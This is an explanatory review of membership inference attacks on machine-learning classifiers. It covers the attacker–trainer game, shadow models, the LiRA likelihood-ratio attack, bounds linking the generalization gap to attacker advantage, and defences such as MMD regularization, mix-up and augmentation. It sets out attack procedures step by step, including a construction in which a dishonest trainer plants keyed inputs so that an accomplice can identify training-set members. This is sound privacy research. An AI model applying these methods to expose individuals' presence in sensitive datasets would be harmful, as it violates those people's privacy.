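# Membership inference: can the generalization gap be closed without losing test accuracy, and do defences hold against attackers who have the weights?

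## What is membership inference, and what is still open?

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the data used to train a machine-learning model. The attacker already has the record, which may be a photograph, a shopping history or a patient's file. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the first such attack to Homer and colleagues, who could tell with high confidence whether a person had taken part in a genetic study, given that person's DNA and the study's summary statistics. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then restricted access to such data, as Li, Li and Ribeiro recount in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2021).

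Suppose a hospital trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) on its cancer patients' files to predict which treatment will suit a new patient. An outsider who has one person's medical history and can tell that it was in the training set learns that this person has cancer. If the files came from an addiction-treatment programme, membership in the training set would reveal that the person took part, which is sensitive even if nothing in the file is. If the hospital had trained on everyone it ever admitted, membership would reveal only that the person was once a patient there, which the outsider probably already knew.

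The harm depends heavily on what the people in the training set have in common. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, argue that detecting membership is not by itself a sign of privacy risk, and that the concern grows when an attack works with very little information about the person. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, are more sceptical. They argue that an attacker can be sure of someone's hidden diagnosis only if the training set covers the whole population, because otherwise the known details might fit somebody else. But if it does cover everyone, membership is no secret. This is a good argument about guessing a missing field from a few known ones, but it is weaker when the attacker has a person's long, distinctive medical history and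 the training set comes from one clinic.

### The membership game

Researchers define the problem precisely as a game between a trainer and an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses the following version.

1. The trainer draws a set of records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The trainer tosses a fair coin in secret. On heads, the trainer picks a record from the training set (a member). On tails, the trainer picks a fresh record from the same population (a non-member).
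3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, gets some form of access to the model, and may draw further records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses heads or tails, and wins if the guess is right.

In the hospital's case, the population is everyone who might have come to the clinic, and the label is the treatment that worked. Members and non-members come from the same population, so the record alone doesn't help an attacker tell them apart. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that, in their version of the game, an attacker without access to the model can do no better than random guessing. The game therefore measures what the model leaks, rather than what an attacker could have worked out about cancer patients in general.

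### Measuring the leak

The usual explanation for why membership inference works is overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data. The generalization gap, g, is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Li and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks averaged 99.4% accuracy on training data and 77.6% on test data, so g was 0.218. Yeom and colleagues state most of their theory in terms of the loss gap instead. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, and training reduces it.

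Overfitting can greatly increase how much a model memorises. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added a random letter, A or B, to the end of each patient's hospital record, then tested whether the trained model favoured the right letter for each patient. A model trained on 228,508 patients scored at most 0.549, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model they deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.000. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random letter, so both scores measure memory of individual patients.

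An attacker's advantage, v, is its accuracy in the game minus 1/2, so v is 0 for random guessing and 1/2 for a perfect attacker. Yeom and colleagues define advantage as twice this value. The crudest attack labels a record a member exactly when the model classifies it correctly, and its advantage is g/2, half the generalization gap.

Advantage is an average over everybody, so it can badly understate the threat from an attacker who identifies only a few members but does so with near certainty. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Ann names ten people as members, is right about all ten, and calls everyone else a non-member. She is right on 1,010 of 2,000 records, an accuracy of 50.5% and an advantage of 0.005. Bob is right about 60% of the members and 60% of the non-members, so his advantage is 0.1, twenty times hers. But he has accused 600 members and 400 non-members, and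 he can't tell which are which.

The comparison gets worse for Bob when members are rare, as they usually are. If the 1,000 members are in a population of 100,000, he accuses 600 of them and 39,600 non-members, so 1.5% of his accusations are right. Ann's accusations would also become unreliable if her method wrongly accused just one non-member in a thousand, because she would name 99 non-members along with her ten members.

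For this reason, Carlini and colleagues want attacks judged by their true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). This is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly labelling very few non-members, such as 0.1%, as members. They give a real example of an attack like Bob, which calls every record with low loss a member. Against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members. Even among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It could reliably recognize non-members by their high loss, but that is of little use to an attacker looking for cancer patients.

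### What the attacker can get at

The game leaves open what "access to the model" means. Five levels matter, from least to most.

| Access | What the attacker obtains | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The predicted category, or the generated text | Services that hide their scores |
| Probabilities | A score for every category | Prediction services that return confidence values |
| Loss | The penalty on the correct answer | Services that return the correct answer's probability |
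| Final weights | Every number in the trained model, hence its internal activations and gradients on any record | Models that developers publish; a company's own staff |
| Updates during training | Successive versions of the weights, or the changes to them | Joint training by several parties |

An attacker at any of the first three levels is a black-box attacker, who can query the model but sees only its outputs. For a classifier, the loss adds nothing to the probabilities, because anyone who knows the correct label can calculate the loss from them. But many commercial interfaces to language models return text without the likelihood of each word, according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026). Attacks that need a loss cannot be used through those interfaces.

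A white-box attacker has the trained weights. This mainly helps by letting the attacker compute the gradient of the loss on a chosen record, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter that loss. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) built attacks on these gradients in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, reasoning that training pushes the gradients on training records towards zero. NIST uses "white-box" in two senses. Its general definition has the attacker knowing everything, including the training data, which would leave nothing to infer, but its passage on membership inference means only that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights.

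Attackers who also observe training are stronger still. The standard case is federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. Each hospital sends its updates to a central server, which combines them and sends back the result. The server can inspect every hospital's updates in each round, and each hospital can inspect the combined updates. Someone who has copies of a model from before and after its owner trained it further on new data is in a similar position, but with only two snapshots.

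Li and colleagues studied black-box attacks because they considered them the more serious threat, since anyone able to query a classifier could attempt one. That reasoning suited the prediction services of the time, whose customers could not download the models, but it fits open-weight models poorly. *ImpMIA* (2025) points out that many developers now release full weights on sites such as Hugging Face. Anyone who can download a model can compute its gradients. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) tells regulators to consider direct access to a model as well as queries when they judge whether it is anonymous. It also warns that measures applied to a model's outputs may not limit what someone with direct access can extract.

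### Reference models and LiRA

Besides access to the model, an attacker needs some idea of how such a model behaves on members and on non-members, and can get it by training models of the same kind. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced these as "shadow models". The attacker gathers data resembling the target's, trains several models on it, and knows which records went into each one. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the shadow models' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members, and applies it to the target's outputs. Against models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% and 74% respectively, or advantages of 0.44 and 0.24.

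This method still applies one rule to every record in a category, even though some records are easier to predict than others. A model will give a textbook case of a disease a low loss whether or not it trained on that patient, but it will give an unusual case a high loss unless it trained on it. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) therefore tests each record separately, comparing whether the target model's output is more typical of models trained with that record or of models trained without it.

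The attacker trains, say, 256 reference models on random halves of the available data, so each record is in the training set of about 128 models and absent from the rest. For a given record, the attacker notes the probability p that each reference model assigns to the correct label. These probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so LiRA converts them to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models, each with its own mean and variance. The attacker then queries the target model once, computes φ, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker labels the record a member. A higher threshold means fewer non-members are wrongly labelled as members.

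For example, suppose the target gives two patients' correct labels the same probability, 99.3%, so that φ is 5 for both, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1. The first patient is an unusual case, with the "in" curve centred on 6 and the "out" curve on 2. The ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. The second patient is a routine case, with the curves centred on 6 and 5.5. The ratio is about 0.7, which is almost no evidence either way. An attack with a single cut-off on the loss would treat the two patients alike.

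An "offline" version of LiRA takes less compute. It trains only "out" models and checks whether the target's φ is unusually high for a non-member. The attacker can reuse the same reference models for records that turn up later. At an FPR of 0.1%, the full version found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The simple loss attack found 0.0% on both. LiRA's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 63.8%, an advantage of 0.138.

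Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that LiRA remains the strongest black-box attack when the attacker can train more than about 128 reference models. They also think earlier tests overstated its performance, because experimenters usually set the threshold using the target's own members, whom a real attacker cannot identify in advance. When the threshold comes from the reference models instead, the false-positive rate drifts from its intended value. LiRA's accusations are also less reliable when members are rare. At the CIFAR-10 rates above, if one person in a hundred is a member, slightly more than half of the accusations would be false. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the set of records LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates changed a good deal, although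 the ranking of records by ratio was steadier.

In theory, the best possible membership test at a fixed false-positive rate compares the probability of all the trained model's weights if the record was in the training set with their probability if it was not. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a neural network, so LiRA uses only the model's confidence on that record. It therefore ignores any other information about membership in the weights, which an attacker who has them might be able to use.

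### The two open questions

Li and colleagues tested a range of black-box attacks on classifiers and proposed a defence that deliberately lowers training accuracy towards test accuracy. The defence roughly halved the average gap on their CIFAR-10 models while keeping test accuracy within one percentage point. Some gap remained, and they ended by asking "whether the generalization gap can be closed completely without reducing the test accuracy".

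The hard part is closing the gap without losing test accuracy. A classifier that recommends the same treatment to every patient has almost no gap, because it does about as well on members as on non-members, but it is useless. They also asked why the gap seemed to limit the advantage of the best black-box attack, a pattern they had observed but could not explain. If that limit is real, closing the gap would defeat all black-box attackers on average. That would not rule out attacks that succeed against a few people, such as Ann's ten victims.

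The question about weights comes from a case that Li and colleagues left to future work. Their experiments included only attackers who could query the model. They knew that Nasr and colleagues had used last-layer gradients to reach advantages larger than the generalization gap, so the gap already looked doubtful as an upper limit for white-box attackers. The same year, Carlini and colleagues said it was also unknown whether gradients, which had improved attacks on average, helped at low false-positive rates. A black-box test cannot show whether a defence has removed the traces of individual records from the model or only kept them out of its outputs.

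## Does a small generalization gap mean that membership is hidden?

Any generalization gap gives an attacker something to work with, and the least it gives is easy to calculate. Suppose the hospital's classifier picks the right treatment for a share a of the patients it trained on and a share b of new patients, so that g = a − b. The attacker uses the baseline attack, calling a patient a member exactly when the classifier gets that patient right. On members, the attack succeeds whenever the classifier does, so its accuracy is a. On non-members it succeeds whenever the classifier fails, so its accuracy is 1 − b. The game presents members and non-members equally often, so the overall accuracy is the average of the two:

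accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b) = (1 + g)/2

Subtracting the 1/2 that guessing would achieve leaves an advantage of g/2. If a defence pushes training accuracy below test accuracy, the attacker can reverse the rule.

Yeom and colleagues, who introduced this attack, proved a more general version for any loss with a fixed maximum. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) gives a similarly simple rule and proves it is the best available to an attacker who knows only the training accuracy, the test accuracy and the proportion of records used for training.

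The baseline attack needs only the predicted label. Some defences round the model's probabilities, blur them, or return only the top few, but the top category stays the same. Li and colleagues made this criticism of several earlier proposals. One of them trains the classifier against a simulated attacker, and its designers reported that it resisted the attacks they tried. Li and colleagues pointed out that the published accuracies still showed a gap, and that the baseline attack would have done better than those attacks. Any defence that leaves a gap of g gives an attacker an advantage of at least g/2.

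This guarantee is about averages, though, and the baseline attack is very imprecise. On Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, it would label nearly every member and more than three quarters of non-members as members. If one record in a hundred were a member, about 1.3% of the records it labelled as members would be members.

### How much better other attacks did

Li and colleagues compared the baseline with six other black-box attacks in 2021. They trained five network designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one network each on shopping records (PURCHASE-100), Texas hospital discharges (TEXAS-100) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The training sets were small, with 20,000 records for PURCHASE-100 and 10,000 examples for each other dataset. They tested every attack on 5,000 records, half of them from the target's training set. Attacks that needed reference models used 50, built exactly like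 the target. The table gives averages for the two CIFAR sets.

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | g | g/2 | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.776 | 0.218 | 0.109 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.984 | 0.366 | 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.332 |
| TEXAS-100 | 0.815 | 0.535 | 0.280 | 0.140 | 0.191 |
| PURCHASE-100 | 0.981 | 0.791 | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

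On every dataset except MNIST, the most successful attack was a single cut-off on the probability of the correct label, or equivalently on the loss. Giving the attacker the full list of probabilities didn't help. On CIFAR-100, an attack tailored to each record had an advantage of 0.211, against 0.308 for the baseline. This doesn't show that tailored attacks are weaker in general, since LiRA also treats each record separately and beats the simple loss attack. Li and colleagues suspected that their tailored attack used the wrong feature or too few reference models.

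When they plotted the best advantage against the gap, for networks with and without defences, they saw a pattern:

g/2 ≤ v ≤ g

The lower half is just the baseline attack. The upper half is the limit on black-box attacks that they could not explain.

But much of their evidence could not have contradicted the upper limit. Advantage never exceeds 1/2, so the limit holds automatically once g reaches 1/2, and all five undefended CIFAR-100 networks had gaps above 0.5. The MNIST row breaks the limit, with an advantage of 0.020 against a limit of 0.018, but that difference is smaller than the 0.007 or so by which chance alone typically moves an attack's measured accuracy on 5,000 test records.

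Better evidence against the limit comes from more accurate networks. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had gaps of 0.08 to 0.10, yet LiRA's advantage was 0.138. Even the simple loss attack reached about 0.10 on the network with the gap of 0.08. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, used only simple attacks without reference models, and some of their CIFAR-10 results also exceed the limit. One network, trained with a moderate penalty on large weights, had a gap of 0.085 and an advantage of 0.096. Another had a gap of 0.135 and an advantage of 0.185. They chose each attack's cut-off with hindsight, which slightly overstates the advantage, but hardly by enough to explain the second case.

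### Why accuracy misses part of the leak

A made-up example shows that the limit can fail completely. Suppose a classifier chooses between two treatments and is right about every member and every non-member, so the gap is zero. It gives the correct treatment a probability of 0.99 for every member and 0.90 for every non-member. An attacker who calls everyone above 0.95 a member is never wrong, so v is 1/2, the maximum.

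The loss gap would have revealed this classifier's leak, since members have a lower average loss. But the average losses can be made equal too. Suppose the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 for every member, 0.99 for half of the non-members and 0.818 for the other half. It is still right about everybody, and the average loss is now about 0.105 in both groups. An attacker who calls a patient a member only when the probability is exactly 0.90 is again never wrong.

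What limits an attacker is how far the whole distribution of outputs differs between members and non-members. Let P be the distribution of outputs for members and Q the distribution for non-members. Every attack amounts to choosing a set A of outputs that lead to an accusation, and its advantage is

v = ½ [P(A) − Q(A)]

The best choice of A contains every output that is more common among members than among non-members. The difference P(A) − Q(A) is then the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. So the best possible advantage is half that distance.

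If the attacker sees only whether the model was right, there are two possible outputs and the distance is the size of the gap, which gives g/2 again. Seeing more of the output can increase the distance but never reduce it, so the lower bound of Li and colleagues' range holds for every model, but the argument doesn't establish an upper bound.

It does suggest why the upper half looked true in 2021. Take an attacker who accuses everyone whose correct label gets a probability above some cut-off, and suppose the cut-off is above one half, so that the model is right about everyone accused. Then

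2v = g + h

where h measures hesitation. It is the share of non-members that the model classifies correctly but with a probability below the cut-off, minus the same share for members. The rule v ≤ g holds for this attack exactly when h is no larger than g. On Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, twice the best advantage was 0.312, of which the gap contributed 0.218 and hesitation 0.094. On Carlini and colleagues' network with the gap of 0.08, the loss attack's figures were roughly 0.20, 0.08 and 0.12. A good network makes few mistakes on new pictures but can still be less sure of them than of the pictures it trained on. As networks improve, mistakes may well become rarer faster than hesitation does. If so, the 2021 pattern was a feature of fairly weak networks, which is probably the best available answer to the question Li and colleagues left open about it.

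Label smoothing, a common training technique, produces something close to the second made-up classifier. The trainer might label a picture 90% cat instead of 100% and spread the other 10% over all the classes. Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested label smoothing along with seven other ways of reducing overfitting. Smoothing cut the advantage of the simple loss attack by 43%. But it raised the advantage of an attack that uses the full list of probabilities, by as much as 59% on CIFAR-100, and the rise was largest where smoothing narrowed the gap most. Kaya and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the smoothed labels, reproducing their even spread more closely for members than for non-members, a difference that an attacker who looks only for low loss would miss.

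The same conflict appears in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), where label smoothing improved the test accuracy of two image networks but made all three attacks on them more precise. In Khalil and colleagues' experiments, the network with a gap of 0.135 and an advantage of 0.185 was also trained with label smoothing, although smoothing slightly lowered its test accuracy. The choice of loss also matters. *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022) reports that attack success is linked to average generalization error in models trained with squared-error loss, but not always in those trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

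Hiding the probabilities does not bring the limit down to g/2 either. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) tries to beat the baseline, which it calls the "gap attack", using only predicted labels. The attacker can query both the original record and altered copies of it, such as a mirrored or shifted photograph. If the model is less confident about a picture, its predicted label is more likely to change when the picture is altered, so the labels of the copies can reveal some of the hidden confidence.

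Yeom and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can produce a model that has a small generalization gap but still lets an attacker distinguish members from non-members almost perfectly. Their construction works, under mild conditions, with any training method whose models generalize well.

1. For each training record, the trainer uses a secret key to compute a random-looking input and a random-looking label, and adds the pair to the training data.
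2. The trainer repeats this with a few more keys, then trains the model as usual.
3. An accomplice who knows the keys takes a patient's record, computes the same inputs and queries the model with them.
4. If the model returns the planted label every time, the accomplice calls the patient a member.

With ten possible labels and three keys, a non-member passes by luck about once in a thousand times. The planted inputs almost never occur naturally, so the gap hardly changes, while the accomplice's advantage is close to 1/2. Yeom and colleagues tried this on image networks and it worked, with very little loss of accuracy. An honest hospital wouldn't do this, but the attack rules out any theorem that limits the leak by the gap alone. Honest learners can also leak without overfitting, including one that outputs only the average of its training records.

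### Who stays exposed when a model generalizes well

The gap still has some use as a warning sign, because models with larger gaps tend to leak more. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) confirmed this on more than a thousand models in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) reports the same tendency for LiRA across gaps from nearly zero to over 50 percentage points.

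The link between the generalization gap and vulnerability is much weaker for attackers who want to be sure of a few members. Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Some networks with identical gaps differed 100-fold in vulnerability, and more accurate networks were generally easier to attack. They also compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The gap was 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet, and average attack success was higher on ImageNet. At low FPRs, however, the CIFAR-10 networks were more vulnerable.

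Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, used a three-step attack to look for exposed records in models with almost no generalization gap. The models were trained on census records, measurements of breast cells and MNIST digits, and their training and test accuracies differed by about 0.01 or less.

1. The attacker trains reference models without the records of interest.
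2. The attacker runs each candidate record through these models and keeps only those with very few near neighbours, judging nearness by the models' last-layer outputs. A record with a close neighbour is a poor target, because the neighbour would affect the model in much the same way.
3. The attacker queries the target model on the remaining records, and accuses a record if its loss is lower than about 99% of the losses expected from models that never saw it.

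The second step selected 16 of 20,000 MNIST images. Long and colleagues tested each image on 100 models, half of which had trained on it, which gave 800 member cases and 800 non-member cases. The attack correctly identified 591 of the member cases and wrongly flagged 42 of the non-member cases. With a much stricter cut-off, it identified 195 member cases and made no false positives.

The attack's success on the 16 images would have been hard to see in an average over all 20,000. Its advantage was about 0.34 on the 16, but would be about 0.0003 overall if it guessed on the rest. The success would also have been hard to see in the generalization gap. A typical training set had 10,000 images, including about eight of the 16. Even if the model got those eight right only because it had trained on them, they would add just 0.0008 to the gap.

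The other two data sets gave weaker results. Among five selected patients, the attack correctly identified a member in 8 of 250 chances and made one false identification. Among 13 people in the census data, it correctly identified a member in 34 of 650 chances and made 12 false identifications. Only the result on handwritten digits is convincing, since the medical result is suggestive at best.

Long and colleagues also compared MNIST models at two stages of training. The early models had 97% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy, and the later ones had 99% and 98%, so the gap was one point in both cases. The attack found 6% of the selected members in the early models and 74% in the later ones, although the selection rule picked a different number of images each time. In a second experiment, they searched for other inputs on which the model's answer would change if it had trained on the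 target record, without querying the record itself. For one person in the census data, the ordinary attack found nothing at the usual cut-off, while this indirect attack identified the person in 14% of the models trained on their record, with no false positives. Training accuracy measures how a model treats its own training records, so it doesn't measure effects on other inputs.

The exposed records are all unusual. Carlini and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 unusual images at a time to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and measuring how far apart LiRA's "in" and "out" curves were for each image. The curves nearly coincided for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, were somewhat further apart for pictures of the same kinds of object from a different collection, and were furthest apart for CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. This makes sense, because a network is unlikely to label a particular frog a truck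 unless it trained on that mistake. But not every exposed record is an error. Some of the exposed digits in Long and colleagues' study were 8s written at uncommon angles, which could help a model read similar 8s later.

Khalil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining the members that a loss attack flagged at an FPR of 1% on their best-generalizing CIFAR-10 network, which had a gap of 0.08. These were mostly atypical images of their classes, such as a cat behind a red net or a tiny bird in a large sky. A technique that highlights the pixels behind a decision often highlighted irrelevant details such as the net. I would not rely heavily on this evidence, because the loss attack did no better than chance at any FPR below 20% on Carlini and colleagues' network. If the same was true here, many of the images were flagged for reasons unrelated to membership.

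Jebreel and colleagues, in their critical review, doubt that these results show a serious threat. They count a model as "non-overfitted" if its gap is at most 10 percentage points, which is generous, since even the baseline attack can have an advantage of 0.05 against such a model. They are stricter about precision, requiring at least 95% of accusations to be right when only one candidate in ten is a member. Long and colleagues' MNIST attack would reach about 61% at its looser cut-off. It made no mistakes at the stricter cut-off, but 800 trials are too few to establish that it would meet the 95% requirement. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also reports much lower precision for LiRA on well-generalized models when members are rare and the threshold comes from reference models.

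In their review, Jebreel and colleagues also object that an attacker who must train many reference models may use more compute than the owner used to train the original. This objection is strong for a large model but weak for a small classifier like the hospital's. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 network, so training 256 of them would take a little over a day.

### Is a zero gap necessary or sufficient?

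The answer depends on what "hidden" means. If it means that no attacker can do better than guessing on average, a zero gap is necessary, because the baseline attack turns any gap into an advantage. But a zero gap is not sufficient. The classifier that was right about everybody had no gap, and an attacker could still do better than guessing. A small gap does little harm by itself. With a gap of one percentage point, the baseline attack is right 50.5% of the time.

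If "hidden" means that nobody can confidently pick out a member, a zero gap is neither necessary nor sufficient. A classifier that is right about every member and has a 10% chance of being wrong about any given non-member has a gap of 0.10. If 1% of people are members and an attacker learns only whether the classifier was right about a person's record, a correct answer raises the probability that the person is a member from 1% to 1.1%. Long and colleagues' MNIST models had a gap about a tenth as large, yet for a handful of unusual digits an attacker could identify a quarter of the members with no false positives in 800 chances.

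## How far can training narrow the gap at the same test accuracy?

A trainer can narrow the gap by raising test accuracy or lowering training accuracy. Collecting more data can also narrow it, mostly by raising test accuracy, but this requires records from more people, which a hospital may not have.

The undefended image networks in these experiments get nearly every training record right, so their gap is close to their error rate on new records. If the hospital's classifier is right about every patient it trained on and about 80% of new patients, better generalization alone can close that 20-point gap only by making it right about every new patient too. Some patients' outcomes can't be predicted from their files, so at least part of the gap has to be closed by lowering training accuracy.

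The gap can be closed without reducing test accuracy by a trivial method that makes privacy worse. The hospital could add a lookup table that returns the wrong treatment for one in five of the patients in the training set. Training accuracy would fall to 80%, and test accuracy would stay at 80% because new patients are not in the table. But the patients in the table would be easier to identify as members of the training set, because a patient whose routine case the classifier gets wrong is almost certainly in the table. A useful defence has to make the classifier treat members as it would have if they had not been in the training set, and the size of the gap is only a rough check on that.

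### Mix-up and a penalty on the difference

Li and colleagues combined two techniques in their 2021 defence, one that tends to raise test accuracy and one that lowers training accuracy.

1. The trainer blends random pairs of training records, a technique called mix-up. A blend of 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The proportions vary at random, and the network trains on the blends instead of the original records.
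2. The trainer also keeps a validation set, which is as large as the training set and shares no records with it. At each step, the trainer runs some training records and some validation records of the same class through the network.
3. The trainer measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are and adds this distance, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the loss.
4. The trainer updates the network using only the part of the penalty's gradient that comes from the training records, and discards the part that comes from the validation records.

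The distance in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for two identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In terms of average similarities,

MMD² = (training with training) + (validation with validation) − 2 × (training with validation)

If training outputs resemble validation outputs as closely as outputs within each set resemble one another, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero. If the network gives the correct answer 99% probability on every training record but between 20% and 99% on validation records, the last term is smaller and the penalty is positive. Because the penalty depends on the whole spread of outputs, it would also be positive for a classifier whose average loss is the same for members and non-members but whose individual losses are spread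 differently.

Step 4 matters because the network could reduce the penalty by becoming either less confident about training records or more confident about validation records. The second would amount to training on the validation set, whose records would then leak too. Li and colleagues checked for such leakage by attacking the validation records of four defended models, and the highest advantage was 0.007.

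The defence cut the average gap from 0.215 to 0.098 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.619 to 0.231 on CIFAR-100, while average test accuracy changed by only 0.001. The best attack's average advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.073 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.318 to 0.133 on CIFAR-100. Results varied a lot between networks. On CIFAR-10, the gap for AlexNet, an older design, fell from 0.337 to 0.089, but on CIFAR-100 the gap for VGG-16 fell only from 0.715 to 0.542. On the Texas hospital records, the gap halved from 0.280 to 0.139. Li and colleagues used the penalty without mix-up on the shopping records, because yes-or-no entries do not blend well. There the gap fell from 0.191 to 0.152, and test accuracy fell by a point.

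In each case they used the heaviest penalty that reduced test accuracy by less than one percentage point. A heavier penalty would have narrowed the gap further but reduced accuracy more, so the figure of 0.098 depends on that one-point limit.

They also tried each technique alone. The table gives averages over five networks on each dataset. The paper reports slightly different averages in different places, and in this comparison the defended CIFAR-10 gap is 0.108.

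| Training method | CIFAR-10 training | CIFAR-10 test | Gap | CIFAR-100 training | CIFAR-100 test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.775 | 0.215 | 0.985 | 0.366 | 0.619 |
| Mix-up only | 0.944 | 0.799 | 0.145 | 0.849 | 0.421 | 0.429 |
| Penalty only | 0.909 | 0.726 | 0.183 | 0.703 | 0.284 | 0.419 |
| Both | 0.883 | 0.775 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.365 | 0.231 |

Mix-up raised test accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100, and adding the penalty then lowered it by 2.4 and 5.6 points. The full defence therefore has about the same test accuracy as ordinary training, but is less accurate than mix-up alone. Compared with mix-up alone, it narrows the gap from 0.145 to 0.108 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.429 to 0.231 on CIFAR-100.

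### Would the validation records have been better used for training?

The comparison also favours the defence because a defended network used 10,000 validation records as well as the 10,000 training records, while the undefended network used only the training records. A hospital with 20,000 files could train an undefended network on all of them.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small modern network, without a defence on between 10,000 and 30,000 pictures. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 lowered the best advantage from 0.130 to 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.317 to 0.194 on CIFAR-100. With the defence and 10,000 training pictures, it was 0.086 on CIFAR-10 and 0.073 on CIFAR-100. So tripling the data did about as well as the defence on CIFAR-10, but the defence did much better on CIFAR-100. Since the defence used 20,000 pictures in all, ordinary training on the same number would probably leak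 somewhat more than the defence on CIFAR-10 and a good deal more on CIFAR-100.

The same paper lists the accuracy of all five undefended networks when trained on the full 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Their average gap works out at 0.101, almost the same as the defended networks' 0.098, but their average test accuracy is 89.5% instead of 77.5%. On CIFAR-100 the gap with full data is 0.339, wider than with the defence, but test accuracy is 65.6% instead of 36.5%. This comparison isn't equal either, because these networks had two and a half times as much data as the defence used in total. But it suggests that holding back half the data lowers test accuracy, and that comparing the defence with a network trained on 10,000 pictures doesn't show this loss.

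Holding the records back has some merit, though. The attacks barely worked on the validation set, so half of the hospital's patients would have had almost no exposure, whereas training on their files would have made them members of the training set.

### Augmentation and early stopping

A trainer who can't get more real data can create altered copies of the existing data (augmentation). Rahmani and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 30,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with various combinations of four kinds of alteration: shifting the picture within its frame (cropping), mirroring it, blanking out a patch (cutout), and a set of colour and shape changes that earlier researchers had tuned for CIFAR-10 (the CIFAR policy). They attacked each network with LiRA. The last column is the share of members LiRA found at an FPR of 0.1%, where guessing would find 0.1%.

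| Augmentation | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Members found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76.55 | 23.45 | 19.56 |
| Mirror | 98.75 | 72.59 | 26.16 | 4.52 |
| Cutout | 99.2 | 76.49 | 22.71 | 9.95 |
| CIFAR policy | 99.4 | 80.75 | 18.65 | 2.91 |
| Cutout and mirror | 98.9 | 81.43 | 17.47 | 4.61 |
| Crop | 95.75 | 84.26 | 11.49 | 0.73 |
| Crop and cutout | 96.81 | 85.29 | 11.52 | 0.63 |
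| Crop, cutout and mirror | 95.35 | 84.16 | 11.19 | 0.54 |
| Crop and mirror | 92.93 | 82.43 | 10.50 | 0.33 |
| All four | 94.94 | 89.15 | 5.79 | 0.18 |

Using all four raised test accuracy by 12.6 points, cut the gap by three quarters and cut LiRA's success more than a hundredfold. Unlike the MMD penalty, this improved all three measures. Most of the narrowing came from better test accuracy, as training accuracy fell by only five points. The remaining gap still gives the baseline attack an advantage of about 0.03.

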